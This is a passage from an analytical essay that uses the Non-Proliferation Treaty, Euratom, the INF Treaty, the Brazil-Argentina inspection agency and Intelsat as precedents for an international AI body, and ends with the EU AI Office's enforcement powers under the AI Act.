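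The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty follows an order of steps similar to Baruch's. Countries without bombs give up the right to build them and open their nuclear plants to inspection at once, while countries with bombs disarm later, with no date set. The Soviet Union had rejected such an order when it had no bomb, but by 1968 the order favoured it, and it drafted much of the treaty with the United States.

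At first the weaker members had some leverage. The treaty was to last 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend it. That gave the five nuclear states a reason to show progress. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, in part because the nuclear states promised to complete a ban on nuclear tests. Governments finished the test-ban treaty the next year, but it has never taken effect. The non-nuclear states can no longer threaten to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty expire, and the concession that many of them had accepted as temporary now has no end date.

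The promise to disarm has been partly kept. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow agreed to cuts. But all five states still have nuclear weapons and continue to modernise them, and none of them has to accept the inspections that the others must.

The treaty has survived this inequality. About 190 countries have joined, and most of them benefit when their neighbours don't have nuclear weapons, whatever the great powers do. That supports the claim that common interest and inspection can sustain an agreement without much trust. But India considered the treaty discriminatory, refused to join, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Pakistan and Israel have not joined either. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006.

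The unequal bargain has lasted, but resentment of it has also made some members unwilling to accept stricter controls. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out accepting further restrictions under the treaty until the nuclear states made progress towards disarmament. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

An AI treaty that let the leading countries keep systems that others had to forgo would probably meet the same resistance. A fixed term would help the weaker members, as long as they kept the right to refuse renewal until the leaders had fulfilled their promises.

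### Euratom's own inspectors

The six members of the Coal and Steel Community accepted much closer control among themselves when they signed the treaty creating the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, in 1957. The European Commission, which has since taken over the work of Euratom's Commission, sends its own inspectors into civilian nuclear plants. If a company breaks the rules, the Commission can take away its nuclear material or put the company under outside management for up to four months. Euratom owns most of the material that could be used in a bomb, although companies that hold it lawfully may use it as they wish.

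Euratom is the closest governments have come to the Acheson-Lilienthal design, but it leaves out what mattered most in 1946, control over material for weapons. Its six founding members had again pooled an industry while keeping their armies separate. Euratom's inspectors have no authority over material meant for defence, so France could build its bomb without their interference.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required Euratom's members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections in addition to Euratom's. West German companies feared that foreign inspectors would learn their commercial secrets, and the governments did not want two sets of officials doing the same work. The treaty allowed countries to make a joint agreement with the IAEA, and Euratom and its non-nuclear members signed one in 1973. The IAEA agreed to use Euratom's inspections and records but kept the right to do its own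 checks.

The Soviet Union objected that inspection by Euratom alone would amount to allies inspecting one another. China could make the same objection if the United States and its allies set up their own AI inspectorate. As the IAEA did with Euratom, an international body could then rely on the allies' inspectors for much of the work, provided its own staff could check the results.

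## Inspection between rivals in the INF Treaty and in Brazil and Argentina

In 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to let American inspectors into its military sites, which Stalin had refused to do in 1946. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed that December, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 1991 Brazil and Argentina, old rivals that had both run secret nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants. These two cases are the best evidence against the claim that rivals must trust each other before they can agree to inspections.

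### Why Gorbachev accepted unequal cuts

The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994). The gap in warheads was even larger, because each of the 654 Soviet SS-20s could carry three and every other missile could carry one. In total, the Soviet missiles could carry about 3,150 warheads and the American missiles 846.

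The bargain was less lopsided than it looks from these numbers. The Soviet missiles could not reach the United States, apart from Alaska, but American missiles in Western Europe could hit Soviet targets within minutes. Gorbachev called one of them, the Pershing II, "a gun pressed to our temple". The Soviet Union gave up more weapons, but those had mainly threatened America's allies, and in return it removed a threat to its own territory.

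Gorbachev also thought the arms race was ruining the Soviet economy. Savranskaya and Blanton show in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that his generals had their own doubts about nuclear war. Soviet plans for a war in Europe assumed that troops would advance 150 kilometres a day. Military studies in 1968 and 1972 found that they could not manage even 50 on a nuclear battlefield, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. Nuclear weapons would therefore cancel out the Soviet advantage in conventional forces.

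At first Gorbachev would accept an INF treaty only as part of a package with limits on long-range missiles and on Reagan's planned missile defences in space. He dropped this condition in February 1987, after his adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a memorandum, mainly about American politics. Reagan had less than two years left in office, and a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened him. Yakovlev argued that a separate INF treaty was the only way to get a bigger agreement on long-range missiles before Reagan left. The two countries did not sign that agreement, START, until 1991, after Reagan had left office.

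The most painful Soviet concession was giving up the Oka, a new missile tested only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit. George Shultz, the American Secretary of State, said that the United States would deploy similar missiles in Europe unless the treaty covered it. Gorbachev agreed at a meeting in April 1987, before Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had arrived. The defence minister, Marshal Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". In May, a West German amateur pilot flew through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square, which gave Gorbachev an excuse to replace Sokolov.

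The Soviet Union had to destroy 239 Oka missiles. By Kydd's reasoning, this concession was evidence that the Soviet leader intended to comply, because a leader who planned to cheat would have had little reason to quarrel with his own generals over the missiles.

Both countries had to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles within three years. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* describes the principle as equal results rather than equal steps. After 29 months, for example, each side could keep only enough deployed intermediate-range missiles to carry 180 warheads in total. The side with more missiles therefore had to cut faster at first. Neither side kept a monopoly while the other disarmed, which the Baruch Plan would have allowed.

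### What the inspectors did

The two governments exchanged lists of every missile, launcher and base that the treaty covered, and updated them every six months. Inspectors from each country checked the other country's lists, watched it destroy its missiles, and returned to make sure it had not replaced them. The table gives the On-Site Inspection Agency's figures up to June 1994.

| Inspection | What the inspectors did | By Americans | By Soviets and Russians |
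|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Counted the missiles and equipment at listed sites, 30 to 90 days after the treaty took effect | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | Watched the other side destroy its missiles | 137 | 109 |
| Closeout | Confirmed that a base had stopped all work on banned missiles | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | Revisited current and former sites, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 times by the end | 105 | 105 |

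The Americans did more baseline and closeout inspections because the Soviet Union had 133 sites and the United States 34. Some of the sites were in allied countries, which had to consent to the inspections.

Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's factories. The Americans chose Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, because it assembled a permitted long-range missile with a stage resembling part of the SS-20. Soviet inspectors watched a former missile plant in Magna, Utah.

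According to the treaty text in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, short-notice inspections covered only listed sites and excluded missile factories. The United States had to rely on satellites and spies to look for secret bases elsewhere in the Soviet Union.

### Whether trust came first

Trust can hardly explain why the INF talks began. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, the year Reagan called their country an "evil empire", and stayed away for more than a year.

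Sources disagree more about 1987. Savranskaya and Blanton think that Gorbachev's two summits with Reagan, in Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986, had begun to replace the Soviet leaders' fear with trust. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, saw the Soviet Union's new willingness to accept inspections as a symbol of growing trust that made the treaty possible.

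Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that doubt about a rival's intentions did more than trust to bring about inspection agreements. Those intentions become harder to read when the rival gets a new leader or runs into political trouble at home. A government that is sure its rival will cheat has no reason to sign an agreement. Once it becomes unsure, it may risk signing one, but only with strict inspections. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate.

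This could work as it does in the earlier assurance game, where a government without inspectors needs to see a 2/3 chance of restraint by its rival before it holds back, and a government with inspectors needs to see a 1/3 chance. A government that sees a 10 per cent chance will race even with inspectors. If political change in the rival country raises the government's estimate to 50 per cent, it will hold back with inspectors but still race without them.

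Vaynman's account fits the American side better, and Savranskaya and Blanton's fits Gorbachev and his closest advisers. The Soviet generals did not share the trust or the hope, and Gorbachev had to bypass them. So the treaty needed some belief that the other side might comply, but much less than it would have without inspections.

Inspection also seems to have created some trust. The Moscow Times (2012) quotes George Connell, a Marine colonel and one of the first American commanders at Votkinsk, as saying he still had great respect for the Soviet officers he worked with. Some inspectors formed lasting friendships. But the Cold War was ending during the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the goodwill came from the inspections. Former inspectors are also more likely than the officials who feared spies to remember the inspections fondly.

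### Why inspection can fail when both sides want it

Rivals use inspection less often than we would expect if it can substitute for so much trust. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating cannot explain this, because an honest state could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. But inspectors also see things that would help their own country in a war.

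In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections must be thorough enough to deter cheating, but not so revealing that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Suppose that it takes a 70 per cent chance of detection to deter cheating, but that any inspections with more than a 50 per cent chance would reveal enough to make an attack tempting. Then no level of inspection will work, even if both sides would prefer a deal. If engineers can redesign the inspections so that the danger begins only at 80 per cent, anything between 70 and 80 will do. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

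In the model, if inspectors could learn nothing except whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Near-perfect monitoring would leave neither side weaker than it would be without an agreement, and both would save the cost of an arms race.

Coe and Vaynman's starkest example is Iraq. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed access to his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons, but he also lived in them. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

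Britain had a milder version of the same problem between the world wars. In 1932 the Admiralty worried that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, because spies could see them being built without inspections.

The INF talks failed in 1983 and succeeded in 1987 partly because the inspections changed. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", but its officials realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in America's most secret factories, so they devised a narrower scheme. At Votkinsk, for example, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their military's secrecy did more to hide waste and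 incompetence than to protect the country. Trust may have contributed to that change, since they came to fear the United States less in the same years.

A neutral inspectorate could help by reporting only whether each side complied. But Coe and Vaynman point out that each side would have to believe the inspectorate was impartial and free of the other side's spies. An international AI inspectorate would need the same reputation before it could inspect anything important.

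### How the treaty ended

The INF Treaty had no end date, but its inspections stopped in 2001, after thirteen years. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The two governments could argue their cases in the treaty's Special Verification Commission, but it had no power to decide who was right. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, citing the Russian missile and China's large force of intermediate-range missiles, which the treaty did not cover. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

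Continuing inspections for longer might not have saved the INF Treaty. Inspectors could visit only listed sites, and monitoring the gates at Votkinsk would not have revealed a cruise missile built elsewhere. American intelligence did detect the missile, but there was no way to make Russia give it up.

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, lasted a little longer. Its inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty. New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, ending the last treaty limits on the world's two largest nuclear arsenals.

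The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents stop, to protect the arms control process. The five years between the American accusation and the withdrawal from the INF Treaty fit this criticism. But the treaty had kept a whole class of missiles out of Europe for most of three decades, and its end did not bring back the 2,692 missiles destroyed under it.

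### Brazil and Argentina open their plants

Brazil and Argentina moved more slowly and built more trust before inspections began. In the 1970s military governments ruled both countries. Both refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they thought it discriminatory, and both developed nuclear programmes that could have led to a bomb. In 1975 Brazil agreed to buy reactors and fuel technology from West Germany, and its armed forces later ran a secret programme alongside the civilian one. Argentina secretly built a uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia.

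Brazil and Argentina settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979. In May 1980 Brazil's president, General Figueiredo, went to Buenos Aires and signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. It provided for joint research and trade in nuclear materials and equipment, but not for inspections. Neither country was a democracy yet, so democracy cannot explain how the cooperation began.

The next steps were small and mostly reciprocal. In November 1983 Argentina's outgoing military government told Figueiredo about Pilcaniyeu before announcing it to the world. Brazil likewise told Argentina in 1987 before announcing that it too could enrich uranium. By then both countries had civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín in Argentina and José Sarney in Brazil. The two had met at the border in November 1985 and set up a joint group on nuclear policy. Alfonsín showed Sarney around Pilcaniyeu in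 July 1987, and the following April Sarney took him to the Brazilian navy's enrichment plant at Aramar.

These visits verified very little, because a president on a tour cannot measure uranium. They were still more informative than a speech, because hosting a visit would have been risky for a government hiding a bomb programme. They also publicly committed each president to openness, which made it harder for the armed forces to return to secrecy.

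In 1990 Brazil's new president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a deep shaft at an air force base in the Amazon that seemed meant for a nuclear test. In July 1991 he and Argentina's Carlos Menem concluded a treaty that banned nuclear weapons in both countries. It also banned nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging canals, which both governments had long insisted they had a right to conduct. The treaty created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro.

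### How the neighbours check each other

Each country reports its nuclear material to ABACC. Argentine inspectors then visit Brazilian plants, and vice versa. The inspectors compare the records with what they find, measure samples, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody moves material between visits. Most inspectors work for their own country's nuclear institutions and join ABACC only for particular missions. They have the expertise to notice something odd and a national interest in reporting it.

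The IAEA also inspects Brazil and Argentina under an agreement signed in December 1991. It works with ABACC but draws its own conclusions, as it does with Euratom.

Brazil and Argentina made fairly equal concessions. Both gave up the option of building a bomb and opened plants they had built in secret to inspection, and their armed forces lost control over part of the nuclear programme. In return, both countries got better access to foreign technology and an answer to foreign critics. They also avoided an arms race that neither could easily afford.

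In *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (2015), an oral history edited by Rodrigo Mallea, Matias Spektor and Nicholas Wheeler, former officials from Brazil and Argentina remembered the rivalry but little fear that the other country was about to build a bomb. Pressure from the United States and other nuclear suppliers, which both countries resented, had helped bring them together.

If the officials' memories are accurate, Brazil and Argentina faced an easier problem than the superpowers did. A government may expect its neighbour to comply because it thinks the neighbour has little to gain from a bomb, but that is not trust in the strict sense. The officials were speaking decades later about a success they could take some credit for, so they may have understated their old fears.

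Inspection still met plenty of resistance. Alfonsín's government wanted mutual inspections in the mid-1980s, but Brazil put them off, largely because its armed forces objected. Outside inspectors were even less welcome. In 2004 Brazil kept the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind screens, saying it had to protect its technology, and the IAEA had to negotiate a way to check the plant without seeing everything. Neither country has accepted the IAEA's more intrusive Additional Protocol. In 2011 the main nuclear exporting countries agreed to accept ABACC membership instead when they sell the most sensitive technology.

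ABACC is a shared institution, which the INF Treaty never had, but it is barely supranational. Brazil and Argentina each appoint two of the four members of its governing commission, so neither can be outvoted. If one country seriously breaks their agreement, ABACC cannot fine it or close a plant, but the other country may suspend or end the agreement and inform the United Nations and the Organization of American States. The INF Treaty gave a wronged party much the same remedy, since either side could withdraw with six months' notice.

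Of the six powers set out earlier, both agreements included gathering information and inspecting, but not punishing anyone or deciding by majority. They show that rivals can check each other with limited trust, but not that a superpower would obey a common body that ruled against it, because no such body existed.

### Technologies that resist inspection

Nuclear plants and missiles also have physical features that make them easier to inspect than many other technologies. Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe studied 24 military technologies in 2023 to find out how much such features matter. They asked how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and industry use it. The second question matters because inspectors of a widely used technology are likely to see secrets unrelated to the agreement.

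| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970. Satellites can check the limits. | Warships, combat aircraft and the missiles in the INF Treaty. States rely on spying or restrict inspections. |
| Military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology. States accept intrusive inspections. | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology and satellites since about 1970. States have agreed on almost no limits that they can verify. |

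Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone" for arms control. The partial exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons but has no real means of verification. Nuclear plants are easier to inspect because they are fairly isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so an Argentine inspector at a Brazilian enrichment plant learns little about Brazil's tanks or aircraft.

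The United States and the Soviet Union also negotiated over anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, so the Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States feared that inspections would expose its most sensitive satellites. The talks failed three times, the last between 1987 and 1989, while the same two governments were signing the INF Treaty and starting to inspect each other's missile bases. Trust between them was presumably much the same in both negotiations, so it cannot explain why only one succeeded. The technology is a better explanation, although Reagan's plans for missile defences in space also gave the United States a reason to avoid limits there.

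Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone. A military system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and letting a rival examine that code could expose many other weapons and products. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. But a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done, which would be too late for the disasters that most worry advocates of an international AI body.

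This forecast is less damaging to proposals to limit the training of all frontier models. AI was not among the 24 technologies, and Vaynman and Volpe were thinking mainly of limits on military uses. If a limit applied to every very large training run, inspectors could measure the chips and electricity each run used and would not have to work out whether the model was military or civilian.

Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option from the 1920s. The great powers could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but this would have badly damaged their economies. A limit on all frontier training would also mean giving up useful civilian AI, and inspectors in a data centre might still learn commercial and military secrets. Governments would therefore have to fear the most capable systems enough to give up some of the benefits, and engineers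 would have to find a way to inspect data centres without exposing those secrets, as the sensor did at Votkinsk.

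## Intelsat and the renegotiation of American control

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, allowed one member to outvote another, unlike the INF Treaty and ABACC, but its founders were mostly allies. The United States created it in 1964 with western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia to own and run a worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States held most of the votes at first, but it had promised to renegotiate, and it gave up its majority in 1973.

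### Why the United States shared the network

In early 1964 the United States was the only country that had launched communications satellites, and its officials thought Europe was many years from building a competing system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, explains why the United States still chose to work with partners. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into space, and President Kennedy wanted a quick American success. A network that served poor countries would also help the United States compete with the Soviet Union for influence there.

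The likely alternative was a private monopoly. In 1960 the telephone company AT&T asked for permission to launch an experimental satellite, and the government had no policy for handling the request, according to NASA. AT&T favoured satellites in medium orbits, which needed expensive ground stations. Its network would probably have linked the United States with Europe, where most of the calls went, and left out the developing world.

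In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company with three directors appointed by the president, to build a global system with other countries. Some senators wanted to keep the technology and lease circuits to foreigners. But imposing an American system on everyone else would have been poor propaganda. The United States also needed some cooperation from other countries, because they had to build or allow ground stations and each had an equal vote in the body that allocated radio frequencies.

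### Who could block what

Each member's votes matched its share of the costs, which the negotiators based on forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic. The treaty text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61 per cent, the Europeans 30.5 per cent, and Canada, Australia and Japan 8.5 per cent between them. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17 per cent in total, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion to make room. Enlargement could therefore never push the American share below 61 × 0.83, or about 50.6 per cent. (Forethought gives 60.1 and 50.5 per cent. The first figure looks like a slip, because 83 per cent of 60.1 is less than half.)

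Intelsat's governing committee decided ordinary matters by simple majority, so the United States could win a vote alone, as long as members with another 8.5 votes attended. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including satellite design, budgets and large contracts, needed 12.5 votes on top of the largest member's, or 73.5 in total. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5 extra votes, or 69.5 in total, if the committee had not agreed after 60 days.

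Suppose the committee had to choose the satellites for the first global network.

| Members in favour | Votes | At first (73.5 needed) | After 60 days (69.5 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61 | Fails | Fails |
| United States and Britain | 69.4 | Fails | Fails by 0.1 |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | Fails | Passes |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5 | Passes | Passes |
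| Everyone except the United States | 39 | Fails | Fails |

A united Europe could delay the American choice for 60 days, but could not stop it if Canada, Australia and Japan agreed to it. The United States had insisted on including those three as a counterweight to the Europeans.

The 60-day rule covered only the first satellites, so Europe could keep blocking decisions on later ones. But this protection would weaken as Intelsat grew. Once new members held about 4.4 per cent of the votes, the United States could reach the higher threshold without European votes if the new members, Canada, Australia and Japan supported it. In practice, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

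The committee could bind its members, but only within limits. Members that lost a vote still had to help pay for the satellites the majority chose, and a member three months late with a payment lost its rights. But the committee could not make a member contribute more than its share of the first $200 million, and any government could leave with three months' notice.

### American control first, a new bargain later

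The American negotiators expected their position to weaken. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) warned that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years". It also predicted that the Europeans would demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting Comsat manage the first one. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival network, but they lacked the technology. Comsat wanted to negotiate with them one by one, but they refused and bargained as a bloc.

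The 1964 agreement was therefore an interim one. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States then had three months to convene a conference. The new agreement had to give all members a say in general policy, and they would try to bring it into force by 1 January 1970. However, the interim agreement would continue until a new one replaced it, so the United States could have kept its majority by refusing to settle.

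The allies could accept this risk because they gave up little by waiting. If the state in the earlier investment example loses only 1 a year instead of 3, because it could not have done much better alone, the required probability falls from 56 to 19 per cent. Three more years of delay would raise it to 44 per cent.

The allies also received some immediate benefits. They got a satellite service and a return on their investment. When their companies' bids were as good as anyone else's, those companies won contracts roughly in proportion to that investment. Members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, except for inventions related to rockets. Rockets that launch satellites can also carry nuclear warheads, so the United States shared only the less dangerous part of the technology.

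Talks on the permanent agreement began in February 1969 and took 27 months. Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation for much of that time, described the talks in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). Comsat wanted to keep control, but the other members wanted an international organisation. Japan and Australia put together a compromise in 1970 that settled many of the disputes.

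The agreement took effect in February 1973. No member could now cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much it used the system. Comsat lost its veto, and its role as manager ended in 1979 after a transitional contract. Each country had one vote in a new assembly. The United States had wanted to prohibit regional networks but accepted a procedure for approving them.

### Why the United States kept its promise

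Control was becoming less valuable to the United States. It had already used its early influence to get geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on Earth and work with simpler ground stations. The network reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. Washburn recalled that Comsat's managers expected American use of the system to grow more slowly than other countries' use, so the American share would shrink in any case.

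Other countries' membership, meanwhile, was becoming more valuable. Intelsat had 69 members when the talks began and 79 when they ended, and a single global system depended on their staying. In August, Stars and Stripes (1968) reported that the Soviet Union had proposed a rival organisation with one vote per country, and said many governments might find it attractive. The Europeans also wanted satellites of their own. This fits the political scientist Phillip Lipscy's theory that international organisations are more willing to change when they face competition, and Intelsat is one of his cases in *Renegotiating the World Order*.

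But the competition was still mostly a prospect, and Europe depended on American rockets. *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, sent to Comsat's president in January 1971, shows how Washington meant to use this dependence. In it U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, wrote that the United States would guarantee to launch a European regional satellite only if two thirds of Intelsat's assembly approved it. The letter also shows that he did not want to push the Europeans too hard, because President Nixon had asked for their money and help with the space programme after Apollo.

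So the United States kept its promise largely because it still needed its partners and had already made the choices it cared about most. A leader whose advantage was growing would have had much less reason to keep such a promise.

The permanent agreement was less effective at restraining the United States later. The assembly could advise against a competing network but could not punish the country that launched one. In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat, and Washburn (1985) pointed out that the United States could ignore the assembly without losing its membership. Fibre-optic cables then took much of the telephone business, and the members privatised the network in 2001. The organisation that remains has 149 member states and oversees the private company (ITSO, 2018).

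### Allies inside, the Soviet Union outside

Most of the founders were American allies, but they did not trust Washington with everything. In 1964 the Pentagon wanted to use about half the capacity of the commercial satellites. Swedish and Austrian officials reportedly said they could not take part in such a system, and the armed forces ended up with separate satellites. The voting rules and the promised conference gave the allies some protection on matters where they did not trust Washington.

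Shared politics mattered less. The founders included two dictatorships, Spain and Portugal, and Algeria and Iraq signed within about a year. Governments could want better telephone calls without sharing American values, and they risked little if they were outvoted on satellite design. This supports the weak claim, since a body with a narrow task needed only a little shared politics. It does not test the strong claim, because the countries with most of the votes were already friendly and the United States eventually made its concession.

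The Soviet Union had a chance to discuss joining, but not on equal terms. Washington first proposed talks in February 1963, and Moscow agreed a year later. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, then recommended waiting until June 1964, when the negotiations with Europe would be advanced enough to make Soviet participation less risky. At the meeting in Geneva, the Soviet delegates objected to a voting system based on telephone traffic that gave the United States a majority. The Americans replied that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the most influence in the early years.

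The Soviet Union had less need of a global network, because most of its long-distance calls were domestic. In 1971 it founded Intersputnik with its allies, and Intersputnik's *Establishment Agreement* shows that the Soviet Union offered them free satellite channels until the end of 1973. The organisation stayed small. By 1985 the Soviet Union was using Intelsat's satellites without joining or accepting its voting system. Access without membership would not be enough for AI governance, which is also meant to restrain the rival.

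Intelsat is therefore good evidence that allies will accept a dominant leader for a limited time, but it is little help in working out how to bring in China.

### An Intelsat for artificial general intelligence

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the Intelsat model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Published in January as unfinished work, it is one of several designs for an international AI body. Nine democracies would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would need its approval to train frontier models outside it.

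The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and votes, and the other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them. The project would reserve 10 per cent for countries that follow its rules and sell the remaining 23 per cent to other countries and to companies. The United States could decide most matters alone, but major decisions, such as when to release a model and what values to train into it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

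The nine founders together would have 67 per cent, just over the two thirds needed for a major decision. But companies' shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all 23 per cent and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77, or 67.5 per cent, and could reach two thirds alone. The only real check would then be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree, which Forethought's draft treaty leaves out.

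The proposal also includes physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If engineers can make it work, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could unlock them without two thirds of the founders.

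These safeguards matter more than the promise to renegotiate. Forethought's draft would replace the interim terms within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. Intelsat's members renegotiated as the American lead was shrinking, but that lead might be larger than ever after AGI. Forethought's 2025 report acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is growing. The allies would do better to settle the permanent terms before AGI, while the United States still needs their chips, money and researchers.

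China could join later but would not be a founder, because Forethought assumes the United States would not accept it as one. Forethought also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. China would still be joining a project with an American majority, much like the one the Soviet delegates objected to in Geneva. If China instead trained frontier models without permission, members would cut it off from trade in AI.

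### Whether Washington would still make the bargain

Anton Leicht answered Forethought's original report in March 2025 with *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. He argues that the United States founded Intelsat when it wanted to lead the free world and was willing to give something up for its allies' support. Now, he writes, it won't make even fairly small concessions to them in return for modest help. He argues that it also needs little from them on AI, since it can regulate its own companies and controls much of the supply of chips. He adds that governments' views of AI change faster than diplomats can finish a treaty.

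Forethought's 2026 proposal contains a reply to Leicht, whom it does not mention. The United States would give up little, because it would still control most decisions, and in return it would get foreign money, foreign talent and a more secure supply of chips. The allies could also threaten to withhold equipment that chipmakers need, such as the Dutch company ASML's lithography machines. Forethought admits that many of these threats are far from likely today, but expects governments to behave very differently if they believe AGI is close and fear losing all their power.

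The allies have more leverage over AI than they had over satellites, when the United States needed none of their technology. But using it would take unusual unity, and the founding group would not include Taiwan, home of TSMC, which makes the most advanced chips. Leicht's objection is convincing as long as Washington thinks it can win alone without sacrificing too much.

Leicht and Forethought both expect governments to act after a shock and want people to prepare proposals beforehand. Leicht would prepare narrow measures that leaders could adopt separately in an emergency, while Forethought would prepare a proposal for a whole organisation. Intelsat took two years to negotiate even with a small group of friendly countries, so the narrow measures are more likely to be ready in time.

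## The EU AI Office as a supranational AI regulator

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order an AI company to withdraw a model from all 27 EU countries. It exercises this power through its AI Office, under the 2024 AI Act. The order binds the company directly and no national government can veto it, so supranational AI governance already exists in the EU.

The Act covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. They must document their models, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. If a model is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10^25 calculations. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission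 could not enforce them until a year later, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

### What the Commission can order

| Power | Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | 91 | Demand the documents it needs to check that a company is complying |
| Evaluate a model | 92 | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to test it, with access to its source code |
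| Request measures | 93 | Tell the company to comply, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine | 101 | Take up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The word "request" in Article 93 of the European Commission's text of the EU AI Act is misleading, because Article 101 allows fines for companies that don't comply. Article 92 requires the AI Office to consult a board of member states before it evaluates a model, but the board cannot stop the evaluation.

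The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the enforcement procedure. Evaluators can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, including access to the model weights. They can also make the company switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity. A company has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before it is fined, but in an emergency the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

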